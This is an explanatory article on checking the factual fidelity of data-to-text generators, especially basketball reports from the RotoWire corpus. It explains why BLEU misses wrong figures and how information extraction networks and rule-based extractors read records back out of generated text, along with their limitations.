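# Information extraction as a measure of fidelity in data-to-text generation

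## Generating text from data and the problem of checking it

In data-to-text generation, a computer program writes prose from structured input, such as a table, a database or a series of sensor readings. It is a part of natural language generation, which also includes programs that start from existing text, such as machine translators. Gatt and Krahmer (2017), in *Survey of the State of the Art in Natural Language Generation*, define data-to-text systems by their input, which is at least partly something other than language. Existing systems write weather forecasts for offshore oil platforms, reports on gas turbine performance, summaries of patient data and accounts of soccer matches.

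A basketball game gives a small example. The box score of a game is a table with a row for each player and a column for each statistic. One can break such a table into records, where a record is a single fact with three parts: an entity, a type and a value. Wiseman, Shieber and Rush (2017), in *Challenges in Data-to-Document Generation*, the paper that proposed fact extraction as a check on generated text, print a box score that contains these four records:

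- (Dwight Howard, city, Atlanta)
- (Dwight Howard, points, 23)
- (Dwight Howard, rebounds, 17)
- (Dwight Howard, assists, 4)

A system might report them in the sentence "Dwight Howard finished with 23 points and 17 rebounds for Atlanta." The sentence leaves out the four assists. That need not be an error, because the data for this game contain 628 records and nobody would want to read a report that listed them all.

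### What to say and how to say it

Researchers have long split data-to-text generation into two jobs, choosing what to say and wording it. Ehud Reiter and Robert Dale, whose late-1990s account of the field became standard, divided it further into six tasks. A program selects the content, orders it, groups it into sentences, chooses the words, chooses how to refer to each person or thing (by full name, say, or as "he"), and finally forms grammatical sentences.

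Gatt and Krahmer illustrate these steps with an example from neonatal intensive care, where the input is a heart-rate signal. The program picks out three brief drops in heart rate (bradycardias), orders them by time, merges them into one message and words it as "there were three successive bradycardias down to 69".

Merging records can produce statements that no single record contains. In one match for Southampton, Sadio Mané scored after 12 minutes 22 seconds, 13 minutes 46 seconds, and 15 minutes 18 seconds. A writer could reasonably report that he scored three times in less than three minutes. Checking that sentence against the data requires counting the goals and subtracting the first time from the last.

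Older systems usually split the tasks among separate modules, each passing its output to the next and following hand-written rules. The wording often came from templates, which are sentences with gaps. One of Gatt and Krahmer's templates has gaps for a player, a team and a minute, which a program can fill to produce "Ivan Rakitic scored for Barcelona in the 4th minute." Because the program copies each value from the data, the number in the text matches the number in the table unless the template or the filling rule contains a mistake.

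Templates produce text with high fidelity, meaning that it states only what the input data support. Many papers call this property faithfulness. *A Systematic Review of Data-to-Text NLG* (Osuji, Castro Ferreira and Davis, 2024) lists it among the advantages of template systems, along with fast responses and close control of style. But somebody has to write the templates, a set written for soccer may be useless for weather, and the texts tend to sound alike.

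### Learning both jobs from examples

Neural systems can do without the separate modules. Their developers collect many training pairs, each containing data and a reference text, which a person wrote about the data. A neural network learns from these pairs to generate text directly from data, so content selection and wording happen in the same computation, without handwritten rules for either.

The typical design of the 2010s was the encoder-decoder model, which joins two networks. The encoder turns the records into lists of numbers, and the decoder produces the text one word at a time. At each step, the decoder computes a probability for every word in its vocabulary, given the encoded records and the words it has produced so far, and the program picks a likely word. A mechanism called attention gives some records more weight than others at each step, so the points column can get a high weight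 when the next word should be a number of points.

Training adjusts the networks so that the words of the reference texts become more probable. For data $s$ and a reference text with words $y_1, \dots, y_T$, it reduces the quantity

$$-\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}, s).$$

Every word contributes one term to this sum, including both the "23" in a sentence about Howard and the "with" before it. The formula does not mark the number as the part that has to be right, and the basic design does not force the decoder to take it from the table. The resulting prose is often more natural than a template's, but it has a new kind of fault. Osuji and colleagues list repetitions, omissions, inconsistencies and hallucinations (roughly, content without support in the input) among the main problems of neural text generation.

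Developers can now give a large language model the data and an instruction, with no training pairs. Faults have become rarer but still occur. *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data* (Song, Efimov-Zhang and Gardent, 2026) cites a 2024 finding that 76 to 86 percent of the texts from several open models with 7 billion parameters contained at least one error of fact or meaning. In the paper's own tests, another language model counted the errors. GPT-4.1, now an old model, averaged 0.12 errors per text on short descriptions of Wikidata entries and 1.05 on descriptions of mobile phones. A model with 1.7 billion parameters averaged 6.10 on weather forecasts, where the input runs to more than 3,000 tokens (words or pieces of words).

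Short inputs are easier to reproduce faithfully. Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?*, gave nine open models between one and nine facts at a time and had a language model rate the fidelity of the resulting sentences from 1 to 5. The two largest models averaged 4.90 and 4.96, and the smallest 3.49. Scores generally fell as the number of input facts rose. Some of the remaining errors were corrections of data that the researchers had deliberately falsified. When the input dated the Battle of White Mountain to 2013, Llama 4 Scout, a model from Meta, wrote the correct year, 1620, although the instructions had told it to reproduce the input exactly.

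### Why a wrong figure matters

A wrong figure in a basketball report is an annoyance, but data-to-text systems also serve readers who have more at stake and often cannot check the text. Neonatal data can be turned into separate texts for doctors, nurses and parents, and the parents are poorly placed to compare theirs with the heart-rate signal. A sentence saying that the rate fell to 96 when it fell to 69 reads as smoothly as the correct one. In financial reports, most of the information is in the figures, and an error of one percentage point in a profit margin can change an investor's view of a company.

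Gatt and Krahmer recall a small earthquake near Beverly Hills in March 2014. The *Los Angeles Times* published a report three minutes later, before any other newspaper, because a program had put the incoming measurements into a template. Publishing that fast leaves an editor little time to compare the report with the data. Companies also sell automatic reports of minor sports matches that no journalist covers. The generated text may be the only account of such a match, so readers cannot check it against another report.

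People can check the generated text, and Wiseman and colleagues thought human evaluation would likely remain necessary in the end. But it is slow and expensive, and a developer who changes a system every week needs an automatic way to tell whether it has improved.

### Why word overlap misses the error

For a long time the usual automatic method was to compare the generated text with a reference text. BLEU, which researchers at IBM devised in 2001 for machine translation, does this by counting shared word sequences. For sequences of one, two, three and four words, one computes the share of the generated text's sequences that also occur in the reference. (If the generated text repeats a sequence, the repeats count only as often as the reference contains it.) The score combines the four shares:

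$$\text{BLEU} = B \,(p_1\, p_2\, p_3\, p_4)^{1/4}, \qquad B = \min\left(1,\; e^{\,1 - r/c}\right)$$

Here $p_n$ is the share for sequences of $n$ words, $c$ is the length of the generated text, and $r$ is the length of the reference. The result lies between 0 and 1, though many papers multiply it by 100.

Each $p_n$ is a precision, the share of a program's output that is correct. Recall is the share of the expected output that the program produced. A generated text consisting only of the words "Dwight Howard" would have perfect single-word precision, since both words occur in the reference, but very poor recall. BLEU has no recall term, so the factor $B$ compensates by lowering the score of texts shorter than the reference.

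We can compare two invented outputs against a reference, the sentence about Howard. The first output swaps the digits of one number, and the second is true but worded differently from the reference.

| Generated sentence | Shared sequences of 1, 2, 3 and 4 words | BLEU | Agrees with the box score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dwight Howard finished with 32 points and 17 rebounds for Atlanta | 10/11, 8/10, 6/9, 4/8 | 0.70 | no |
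| Atlanta got 23 points and 17 rebounds out of Dwight Howard | 8/11, 5/10, 3/9, 2/8 | 0.42 | yes |

The false sentence keeps ten of the eleven words and scores much higher. The error lowers its score from 1 to 0.70, but the drop is that large only because the sentence is so short. In a 300-word report that otherwise matched its reference exactly, one wrong number in the middle would leave BLEU at 0.99. Real reports never match their references exactly, and ordinary differences in phrasing change the score by far more than 0.01. Wiseman and colleagues considered BLEU perhaps reasonable for short texts but unsatisfactory for whole documents, where they thought it mainly favours fluency over conveying the important information.

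Other automatic metrics share BLEU's problem. Sai, Dixit and colleagues (2021), in *Perturbation CheckLists for Evaluating NLG Evaluation Metrics*, tested 25 of them by altering sentences in one respect at a time, such as changing a cricketer's year of birth from 1990 to 1950 or naming Kate instead of Cameron as the director of *Titanic*. They also asked people how much they would change their own scores for the altered sentences, and for several kinds of alteration the metrics' scores did not match people's judgments. They found that human ratings of fluency in data-to-text output have very little correlation with ratings of how well the text covers the data, so a single score for overall quality cannot replace a check of the facts.

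BERTScore, a newer metric based on meaning, compares the vectors that a neural language model assigns to words, so a synonym can earn nearly full credit. This helps with the true paraphrase in the table but much less with the false sentence, because "23" and "32" are similar words in similar surroundings. *FinNuE* (2025), a test of BERTScore on financial statements, found that the metric largely ignores the size of numbers. In one part of the test, the metric had to rank several versions of a statement by how far their figures had moved. On figures altered by rule, the rank correlation with the correct order was only 0.34, where 1 would be perfect. A version of the underlying model with extra training on financial text did no better.

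### Reading the facts back out

A person with the box score could check the sentence without a reference text. She would read that Howard had 32 points, find 23 in his row, and mark the sentence wrong. Computers have done the first step, getting the claim from the sentence, for decades through information extraction, the automatic conversion of ordinary text into structured facts. An extraction program turns a news sentence about one company buying another into an entry with a buyer and a company bought. It would turn the false sentence about Howard into the record (Dwight Howard, points, 32). The input records have the same form, so the program can then look up Howard's points there and compare.

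Wiseman and colleagues based their method on the intuition that judging a document is easier than writing one, and in particular that extracting facts from a text is much easier than generating a text that conveys the right facts. This is plausible because a generator has to choose among hundreds of records, order the ones it chooses, and describe them over several paragraphs, and a mistake at any point can spoil the result. An extractor takes a name and a number from the same sentence and decides which of a few dozen types, if any, connects them. A fairly simple extractor may therefore be reliable enough to check an unreliable generator.

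The output of such a check is also easy to inspect. A failed lookup identifies one player, one statistic and one wrong value, which a person can verify in seconds, whereas a BLEU score of 0.70 does not show which word is wrong.

Wiseman and colleagues limit the proposal to texts whose main purpose is to convey information from the data, such as game summaries. It is less useful for a poem or a persuasive letter, where few sentences correspond to a record. The method also depends on the extractor's accuracy. If the extractor reads a true sentence but attributes Howard's 23 points to a teammate, the lookup will fail and the generator will be wrongly charged with an error. If the extractor misses a sentence, any error in it goes uncounted.

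## What a corpus of basketball reports showed about neural generators

Wiseman and colleagues published their check together with a new corpus, a collection of texts each paired with the data it describes. By 2017 neural generators scored well on the usual corpora, but those contained only short texts, and Wiseman and colleagues doubted that success on them meant much for whole documents.

### Why the earlier benchmarks were too easy

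A benchmark is a dataset on which researchers compare their systems. The two most popular benchmarks for data-to-text generation were RoboCup (2008), which has brief comments on simulated soccer matches, and WeatherGov (2009), which has local forecasts from a US government website. WikiBio (2016) is much larger and has the opening sentences of Wikipedia biographies. The table compares these three with the two new basketball collections, RotoWire and SBNation.

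| | RoboCup | WeatherGov | WikiBio | RotoWire | SBNation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of examples | 1,900 | 22,100 | 728,000 | 4,900 | 10,900 |
| Words per text | 5.7 | 28.7 | 26.1 | 337.1 | 805.4 |
| Records per example | 2.2 | 191 | 19.7 | 628 | 628 |
| Record types | 4 | 10 | 1,700 | 39 | 39 |
| Different words in the corpus | 409 | 394 | 400,000 | 11,300 | 68,600 |

A RoboCup generator gets about two records and writes about six words, so it has almost nothing to select or arrange. WeatherGov supplies many more records, but its forecasts use only 394 different words. WikiBio has a huge vocabulary, but each text is a single sentence. On WeatherGov, a 2016 system by Hongyuan Mei and colleagues reached BLEU scores in the 60s and 70s out of 100, which is very high for any text generation task.

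Reiter (2017) argued in *You Need to Understand your Corpora! The Weathergov Example* that a computer program had probably written most of the forecasts, which may explain those scores. Weather agencies had used rule-based generators since the early 1990s for this kind of forecast, which follows the weather at one place over time. A typical forecast from the same website begins "Patchy frost before 8am. Otherwise, sunny, with a high near 64." A network that learns to write such sentences is recovering rules that a programmer wrote by hand. Yet most papers that used the corpus presented their methods as a way to do without handwritten rules.

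Reiter was partly guessing, and he acknowledged that human forecasters might have edited some of the texts. But he asked Percy Liang, who had collected the corpus, and Liang agreed that in retrospect a rule-based system had likely produced them. If so, WeatherGov was also an unusually easy test of fidelity, because a rule-based program words the same data the same way every time and adds no outside knowledge.

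### Two collections of game reports

Wiseman and colleagues wanted a harder test, using texts that were easy to collect along with their data. Their check also required texts that mainly convey the data. Reports of sports games met both requirements, and researchers had been writing programs to generate them since the 1990s.

RotoWire is a website for fans of fantasy basketball, where people pick imaginary teams of real players and score by how those players perform. Its professional writers provide plenty of the statistics its readers care about. The corpus has 4,853 of its reports on games in the NBA, the North American professional league, from January 2014 to March 2017. Each report comes with two tables. The box score has 24 types of record for players, including points, minutes, fouls, and shots attempted and made. The line score has 15 types for teams, including points in each quarter,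 total rebounds, and wins and losses so far that season.

Wang (2020) found in *Revisiting Challenges in Data-to-Text Generation with Fact Grounding* that about 40 percent of the content in the basketball reports matches no record in the tables.

The split between training and test data was also flawed. Wiseman and colleagues assigned reports at random, 3,398 for training, 727 for tuning and 728 for testing, but some games had more than one report. Iso, Uehara and colleagues (2019) noticed in *Learning to Select, Track, and Generate for Data-to-Text* that some games had one report in the training data and a similar one in the test data. A system could therefore be tested on a game whose tables and outcome had been in its training data, which probably raised its scores a little. Iso and colleagues built a version of the corpus with one report per game. Since 2020, harvardnlp has recommended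 a different corpus, SportSett:Basketball, on the original corpus's web page, *boxscore-data*, partly because of this overlap.

The second collection, SBNation, contains 10,903 reports that fans wrote for other fans, going back to 2006. It has more than five times as much text as RotoWire, which should help a neural network, but the writing is very informal and often strays from the game's statistics. Even after Wiseman and colleagues removed tweets, photos and every paragraph with fewer than two numbers, the best model reached a BLEU score of only 1.78, compared with about 14.5 on RotoWire.

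Perplexity on SBNation was 33.34, compared with between 7 and 8 on RotoWire. Perplexity is the exponential of the average training loss per word, and is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing among at each step. Wiseman and colleagues attributed the poor result on SBNation to noise in the reports and to the many reports about matters outside the tables. A network cannot learn to derive a sentence from an unrelated table, however many such sentences it sees. They then dropped SBNation, so everything below concerns RotoWire.

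### Copying, reconstruction and templates

All the neural generators in the comparison extended one base model, an encoder-decoder with attention. The encoder turns each record into a vector of 600 numbers that represents its entity, type and value, and whether it belongs to the home or away team. The decoder is an LSTM, a kind of network common at the time that carries memory from one word to the next.

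The base model has to learn from examples to write "23" when its attention is on a record with that value. Copying is meant to spare it the trouble. A model with this extension can also take the value of a record and put it straight into the text. Let $z_t$ be 1 if the model copies word $t$ and 0 if it picks the word from its vocabulary. The probability of a word is then the sum over the two routes:

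$$p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, s) = \sum_{z \in \{0,1\}} p(y_t, z_t = z \mid y_{<t}, s)$$

Here $s$ is the data and $y_{<t}$ stands for the words so far.

Wiseman and colleagues tried two versions of copying. In joint copying, the vocabulary words and the record values share one probability distribution at each step. Suppose the text so far is "Dwight Howard finished with", and the model gives a score of 6 to the word "a", 3 to copying Howard's 23 points and 1 to copying his 17 rebounds. The probability of 23 is 3/10. Training can raise it by lowering the score of "a", which doesn't help the model distinguish 23 from 17.

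Conditional copying splits the decision in two:

$$p(y_t, z_t \mid y_{<t}, s) = p(z_t \mid y_{<t}, s)\; p(y_t \mid z_t, y_{<t}, s)$$

The model first estimates whether to copy. If it copies, it divides the probability among the records alone, so 23 has a probability of 3/4 in the example. Training can raise that probability only by favouring 23 over the other records, which is what the model needs to learn.

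Training the conditional model required knowing which words in the human reports were copies, but nobody had marked them. Wiseman and colleagues counted a word as a copy if some record had that value and the same sentence named the record's player or team. In the game where Howard had 17 rebounds, Dennis Schröder scored 17 points, but his record can't be the source of a "17" in a sentence that names only Howard. Several records can still match. Thabo Sefolosha had 5 assists, 5 rebounds and 5 baskets in that game, so if a report gives him "5 rebounds", the training method accepts any of the three records as the source.

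So a copied number is certain to be in the tables somewhere, but it may belong to a different player or a different column.

The reconstruction losses were meant to make the decoder use more of the data over a longer stretch of text. During training, a small extra network takes the decoder's internal states for up to 100 words and predicts three records from them. For each prediction, training raises the probability of whichever real record is already most probable. This pushes the decoder to keep information about the records in its internal states. One variant also penalizes large differences between the three predictions, measured by total variation distance, which might help when a passage does not contain enough information for three separate records.

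Reconstruction resembles the extraction check in that both recover records from what the generator produces. But reconstruction is used only during training, where it recovers them from the decoder's hidden states, so it does not check the finished text.

The last system was a template with no training, included to show how well a little knowledge of basketball reports could do by itself. It produced eight sentences about every game. The first gave the teams, their season records and the score, and the next six described the six highest scorers in a fixed pattern. Even this system's output contained invented facts, because the closing sentence had gaps only for the names of the two teams. Every report therefore had the winners playing next at home against the Dallas Mavericks and the losers travelling to play the Chicago Bulls.

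### A report with the wrong winner

Wiseman and colleagues print a report by the conditional copy model to show what the neural systems could do. The model used beam search, which kept five likely partial texts at each step instead of only one. The report is about the Utah Jazz and the Houston Rockets, and its figures match a game of 15 April 2015. Houston won that game 117–91 at home, according to Basketball Reference's *Utah Jazz at Houston Rockets Plus/Minus, April 15, 2015*.

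Given the correct tables, the template system would have begun "The Houston Rockets (56-26) defeated the Utah Jazz (38-44) 117-91" and then said that James Harden scored 16 points and had 11 rebounds. These sentences are dull but accurate. Its closing sentence, about each team's next game, would have been half right by luck. Houston did play Dallas next, in the first round of the playoffs (UPI, 2015), but Utah's season was over.

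The neural report is much livelier. It has Utah shooting "a meager 19 percent from deep", which is how a sportswriter would put it. That figure and the report's other three shooting percentages are correct for the real game, but the full box score in Land of Basketball's *Game Stats* shows that most of the rest is wrong.

| The generated report | The game |
|---|---|
| Utah beat Houston 117–91 | Houston beat Utah 117–91 |
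| Both teams had 38 wins and 26 losses | Utah had 38 wins and 44 losses, Houston 56 and 26 |
| Utah won the first quarter 31–15 | Houston won it 31–20 |
| The Rockets out-rebounded the Rockets 49–49 | Houston had 49 rebounds, Utah 44 |
| Derrick Favors and James Harden led Utah | Harden played for Houston |
| Favors had a game-high 15 points and four assists | Favors had 4 points and one assist; Harden's 16 points were the game high |
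| The game was in Salt Lake City | It was in Houston |

Many of the wrong numbers belong to a different team, player or quarter. The season record 38–26 combines Utah's wins with Houston's losses. Utah scored 15 points in the second quarter, not in the quarter the report gives. Houston's Terrence Jones, not Favors, had 15 points. One would expect such mistakes from a model that can copy values but often picks the wrong data record. The wrong total for Favors also makes the report contradict itself. It correctly says he made two of his six shots and no three-pointers, which is worth four points. He would have needed eleven free throws to reach 15, but he took only one and missed it.

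The rebounding sentence is stranger. Houston did have 49 rebounds, so each half of the comparison matches the data, but the comparison as a whole is impossible. A program that checks one record at a time could mark the sentence as correct.

The report also contains statements that go beyond the tables. The line score has no column for the arena, so the model presumably named Salt Lake City because reports of Utah's victories often do. Wiseman and colleagues call a phrase about the Rockets winning "in front of their home crowd" a hallucination that is both incorrect and unsupported. The example is less clear than they suggest, because the Rockets did win at home that day and the data mark the home team, although they contain nothing about a crowd. But the phrase contradicts the report's own statement, three sentences earlier, that the Rockets had lost in Salt Lake City.

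The neural report may name the wrong winner because its input data was wrong. In January 2018 harvardnlp corrected some line scores in which the two teams' names were swapped. The paper's sample game, the one with Howard's 23 points, contains this mistake. Its team table gives Miami 103 points and Atlanta 95, while the human report next to it has Atlanta winning 103–95. If the Jazz–Rockets table had the same mistake, the generator received data in which Utah won and reported that result faithfully. The template system would have named the wrong winner too. But a swapped table would also credit Utah with Houston's good shooting, so the neural report would then be wrong about the percentages instead of the winner.

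Other neural systems of the next few years made similar mistakes. Iso and colleagues cite a generated report that credited Kawhi Leonard with the 19 points his teammate LaMarcus Aldridge scored. They also note that the models often mentioned the same record several times. Wang quotes a generated sentence in which Houston outscored Denver 59–42 in the third quarter and won "on the road". Houston scored 108 points in the entire game and was playing at home.

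### What made the task hard in 2017

Wiseman and colleagues concluded that neural systems wrote fluently but were poor at selecting content and at keeping a long text in order. Wang later matched an enlarged version of the corpus to its tables and found that the average human report mentioned about 27 records, which means a writer selects roughly one record in twenty. The training data do not mark which records deserve a mention, and the answer changes from game to game. For example, four rebounds may be worth mentioning for a star but not for a substitute.

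After choosing a record, the generator must attach its value to the right player and statistic. This is difficult because box scores contain many small numbers that repeat. In the Jazz–Rockets game, for example, nine players had exactly two rebounds. A model that has learned to put a plausible number after a player's name will often produce a sentence that is true of a different player.

The report also has to stay consistent for more than 300 words. The training method made this harder to learn, because it cut each report into blocks of 100 words and did not carry corrections from one block back to an earlier one. The network therefore got little practice at making its last paragraph agree with its first. But this can't explain every inconsistency. In the Jazz–Rockets report, Utah makes the quick start in the second sentence, but the third treats it as Houston's, and both sentences are within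 the first 100 words.

These networks were small by later standards and learned from only a few thousand reports, so their failures show the state of neural generation in 2017, not its limits. The measurement problem depended less on the technology. The conditional copy model, which produced the Jazz–Rockets report, had the highest BLEU score in the comparison. The template system had the lowest, although nearly all the facts the extractor found in its texts were correct. A developer who relied on BLEU would have picked the wrong system for readers who wanted to know what happened in the game.

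Wiseman and colleagues thought the texts generated at the time were "sufficiently bad in sufficiently obvious ways" that a better automatic measure could find many of the faults.

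## How facts are extracted from a generated text

Wiseman and colleagues proposed a check that uses a program to turn a report back into records. The program first uses simple matching to find the names and numbers in each sentence and pair them. A group of neural networks then classifies each pair as one of the 39 record types in the tables, or as unrelated.

### Names, numbers and pairs

The program first splits the report into sentences with NLTK, a standard language-processing library. In each sentence, it picks out words that match a player, team or city in the game's tables as candidate entities. Another library, text2num, finds the numbers and converts number words, so "seventeen" becomes 17. The tables store percentages as fractions, which also need converting. A shooting percentage of 0.54 becomes 54, as a sportswriter would write it.

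The program then pairs every entity with every number in the same sentence. "Dwight Howard finished with 23 points and 17 rebounds for Atlanta" has two entities and two numbers, so it gives four pairs. Two of them, (Dwight Howard, 23) and (Dwight Howard, 17), represent facts. The other two, (Atlanta, 23) and (Atlanta, 17), join a team to one player's statistics, and the networks should classify them as unrelated. A sentence with three players and six numbers has 18 pairs, of which probably no more than six are facts.

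This procedure cannot check seven of the 39 record types, because they hold a name, a city or a playing position and every pair it considers contains a number. For example, the sentence about Howard also states that he plays for Atlanta, which the tables record, but the extractor never returns that fact. If a generated text said he played for Miami but gave his points and rebounds correctly, the check would miss the error.

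### Labels without annotators

Training the networks requires many thousands of pairs labeled with their correct types. A program can add these labels automatically because the corpus includes the tables for each human-written report. For each pair in a report, the program searches the tables for a record with the same entity and value. If it finds one, it uses that record's type as the label. Otherwise it labels the pair "unrelated".

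Matching can also label the pairs, but the networks are necessary because matching finds only true facts. If a generated sentence gives Howard 32 points and none of his records has the value 32, matching would label the pair as unrelated and miss the error. The networks learn to use the wording instead. They can classify (Howard, 32) as points because the word "points" follows the number, and the lookup then correctly fails to find that fact in the records.

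The labels made by matching against the tables are sometimes wrong. For example, the team names are swapped in the sample game's tables, so matching would label (Miami Heat, 103) as the team's points and (Miami Heat, 95) as unrelated, when the reverse is correct.

Matching can also mislabel a number by coincidence. Thomson, Zhao and Sripada (2020), in *Studying the Impact of Filling Information Gaps on the Output Quality*, print a human-written report on a February 2015 game between Atlanta and Washington. One sentence mentions recent games in which Atlanta's Al Horford reached 20 points and 10 rebounds. In the Washington game he had 13 rebounds and made 10 baskets, so matching would label the 10 in "10 rebounds" as field goals made, the statistic for baskets scored in open play.

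More often, a pair matches several records, which also complicated training the generators to copy. Thabo Sefolosha's 5 in the sample game could be assists, rebounds or field goals. Matching compares only the name and the number, so it returns all three types even if the report says he "added five rebounds".

### Training with several possible answers

Wiseman and colleagues handled this with a loss that accepts any of the matching types. Let $e$ be an entity in a sentence, $m$ a number, and $t(e, m)$ the set of types that match the pair. The set contains only "unrelated" if no record matches. Training adjusts the network's parameters $\theta$ to reduce

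$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{e,m} \log \sum_{t' \in t(e,m)} p(t' \mid e, m; \theta).$$

The loss for each pair is the negative logarithm of the total probability that the network assigns to the matching types. It is called a latent-variable loss because the true type is a variable that is not identified in the training data.

Suppose that a half-trained network reads the sentence about Sefolosha's five rebounds and gives these invented probabilities:

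| Type for (Thabo Sefolosha, 5) | Matches a record | Half-trained | Well trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assists | yes | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Rebounds | yes | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| Field goals made | yes | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| All other types and "unrelated" | no | 0.40 | 0.05 |

The loss for the half-trained network is $-\log(0.20 + 0.30 + 0.10) = -\log 0.60 \approx 0.51$. For the well-trained network it is $-\log 0.95 \approx 0.05$. If the program had instead picked one of the three types at random as the label, and picked assists, the well-trained network's loss would be $-\log 0.02 \approx 3.9$ for a correct answer.

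The loss would also be 0.05 if the network gave 0.90 to assists and 0.02 to rebounds, so the network cannot learn which type is right from this sentence alone. It can learn this from other sentences. For example, "17 rebounds" has only one acceptable answer for Howard, because 17 matches his rebounds and none of the other statistics that the paper prints for him. Over thousands of reports, rebounds is the only type that consistently matches numbers next to the word "rebounds".

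The network then applies what it has learned from the clear cases to the ambiguous ones. In each training step, the loss raises the scores of the matching types in proportion to their current probabilities, so the most probable type gains the most. For the half-trained network above, the scores for assists, rebounds and field goals rise in the ratio 2 to 3 to 1.

Iso and colleagues conjectured that this loss makes the extractor more robust than matching alone, and they used the extractor to mark the facts in the human-written reports on which they trained their generator. Their argument is convincing for cases like Sefolosha's, where the right type is among the matches, but not for Horford's 10 rebounds, where the only match is wrong. In that case, the network depends on correct labels being much more common than wrong ones.

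### Six networks

All pairs from a sentence share the same words, so the input must also identify which pair the networks are classifying. Each word is represented by a 200-dimensional vector for the word itself and two 100-dimensional vectors, one for its distance from the entity and one for its distance from the number. For example, "rebounds" is one position after the number in the pair (Howard, 17) and four positions after it in (Howard, 23).

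Three of the six networks are convolutional. They slide small pattern detectors, called filters, along the sentence, covering two, three or five words at a time, with 200 filters for each width. A filter might respond strongly to a number followed by "rebounds", and the network keeps only each filter's strongest response in the sentence. The other three are LSTMs, the kind of network that the generators used as decoders. They read the sentence once forwards and once backwards, so they can connect words that are further apart.

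Each network outputs a probability for each of the 39 types and for "unrelated". The extractor combines the predictions of all six networks as an ensemble. Networks that differ in design or in their random starting values tend to make partly different errors, so combining their predictions cancels out some of the errors.

### How accurate the extractor is

Wiseman and colleagues report that the extractor is over 90 percent accurate on data they kept out of its training. It finds about 60 percent of the facts that the reports state and the tables support.

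Extraction accuracy limits how high a faithful text can score, because a misread statement usually counts as an error in the text. In the human-written reports, 92 percent of the extracted records matched the tables. Some of the other 8 percent must be misreadings, though human writers also make mistakes and mention other games.

An extractor with low recall can miss real errors, and misreading correct facts adds false ones. Suppose a report states 30 facts of the kinds in the tables and gets 3 of them wrong. An extractor with 60 percent recall would return about 18 of the facts, including perhaps 2 of the 3 errors. If it also misread a tenth of the 16 true ones, between 3 and 4 of the 18 records would fail the lookup. The report would appear to be about 80 percent correct when it was 90 percent correct, and one real error would go undetected.

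Later versions have better recall. Iso and colleagues retrained the extractor on their cleaned corpus and measured 93.4 percent precision and 75.0 percent recall. Wang cites 94 percent precision and 80 percent recall for another updated version. But the labels for such tests appear to come from the same matching as the training labels. If so, an extractor that repeated the mistake about Horford would be marked correct.

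The extractor's error rate depends on the style of the text, so it can affect which of two systems scores better. In *Selecting, Planning, and Rewriting*, Miculicich, Marone and Hassan (2019) translated German versions of RotoWire reports into English by machine and ran an extractor on the result. Of the records extracted from the translations, 94.1 percent matched the tables, against 92.3 percent for the original human reports. A translation is unlikely to be more accurate than its source. Miculicich and colleagues attribute the higher score to the machine's use of fewer pronouns and name variants, which made the players and teams easier for the extractor to recognise. A generator can therefore gain a couple of points by writing more plainly, without being more accurate.

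### Where extraction breaks down

The extractor processes each sentence separately, so it can't link a pronoun to a name in an earlier sentence. In a report printed by Thomson and colleagues, one sentence says that Atlanta's Kyle Korver had six points, and the next says that he "dished out six assists". The second sentence contains no name, so the extractor has no entity to pair with the six. If a generated report used a pronoun in the same way and got the number of assists wrong, the extractor would miss the error.

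The same report introduces Washington's Bradley Beal with his 18 points and 11 rebounds in an earlier game against Charlotte. The next sentence gives his 23 points in this game but calls him "he", so the extractor can't return the 23. It may return the 18, since a record has no place for the date of a game, and comparing that with Beal's points in this game would count a true statement as an error. The training labels offer some protection, because figures from earlier games usually match nothing in the tables, and the networks can learn that a phrase like "coming off" often precedes an unrelated number.

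Number words can also cause false matches when they are part of a name, as in "three-point line", which sportswriters mention often. Korver had three rebounds and three field goals in the sample game, so a sentence saying he missed a shot from the three-point line would produce a pair that matches both records. Wiseman and colleagues made the program ignore "three-point" and certain other misleading expressions.

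A statement about statistics may contain no number. For example, a "double-double" means that a player reached ten in exactly two of five categories, such as points and rebounds. If a generated text wrongly states that a player had a double-double, the error can be checked against the data, but the extraction program has no number to pair with the player.

The extractor ignores facts that have no record type. Human reports usually open with the day of the game and often name the stadium, and many end with each team's next opponent. The original tables contain none of this, so an invented weekday produces no record. Thomson and colleagues added such information to the tables, including the weekdays of the current game and of each team's next one, and extended the labelling rules to recognise it. They then had to retrain the extractor. They also used separate seasons for training and testing,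 because otherwise the extractor might have been checking reports it had learned from.

A correctly extracted record can match the table even when the sentence it came from is false. Wang quotes a generated claim that the Miami Heat forced 20 turnovers (losses of the ball to the other team) from the Philadelphia 76ers. The Heat had committed those 20 turnovers themselves. An extractor that connects the Heat with 20 and "turnovers" still returns a record that matches the table.

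### Hand-written rules

Wang replaced the networks with rules. These rely on the fact that sportswriters usually finish with one player before moving on to the next. The program can therefore assign "he" to the last player mentioned and "they" to the last team, and search only that entity's records. It uses other rules to identify the record type from the wording, so that "Channing Frye furnished 12 points" becomes a record of Frye's points. The program also converts number words to numerals, standardizes player and team names, and corrects for differences in how the report and the table round percentages.

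Wang estimates that the rules find the facts in human reports with 98 percent precision and 95 percent recall. The rules connect 74 percent of the numbers in the reports to a record, partly because they cover 61 record types instead of 39. Many of the new types are sums and differences that the program computes from the existing tables, such as a team's points in the first half or its lead after a quarter. They add about 1.3 records per report.

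Rules look better than networks on these figures, and Wang reports that they took about as much effort. But he developed them for human reports, and a neural generator's text may not follow the patterns they depend on. If a generated report mentions Howard, then Korver, then says "He finished with 23 points", the rule assigns the points to Korver, even if Howard scored them. The rules are also specific to basketball, so checking weather forecasts would require new ones, whereas the networks can learn from any corpus that pairs texts with tables, provided that matching produces usable labels.

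### German reports and baseball

*Findings of the Third Workshop on Neural Generation and Translation* (Hayashi, Oda and colleagues, 2019) describes an attempt to use the method in German as well as English. The organisers ran a shared task, a competition in which several teams work on the same data, with outputs in both languages. Professional translators translated 723 RotoWire reports into German, sentence by sentence. The tables did not need to change, but each language needed its own extractor, so the organisers trained a separate ensemble of six networks for each.

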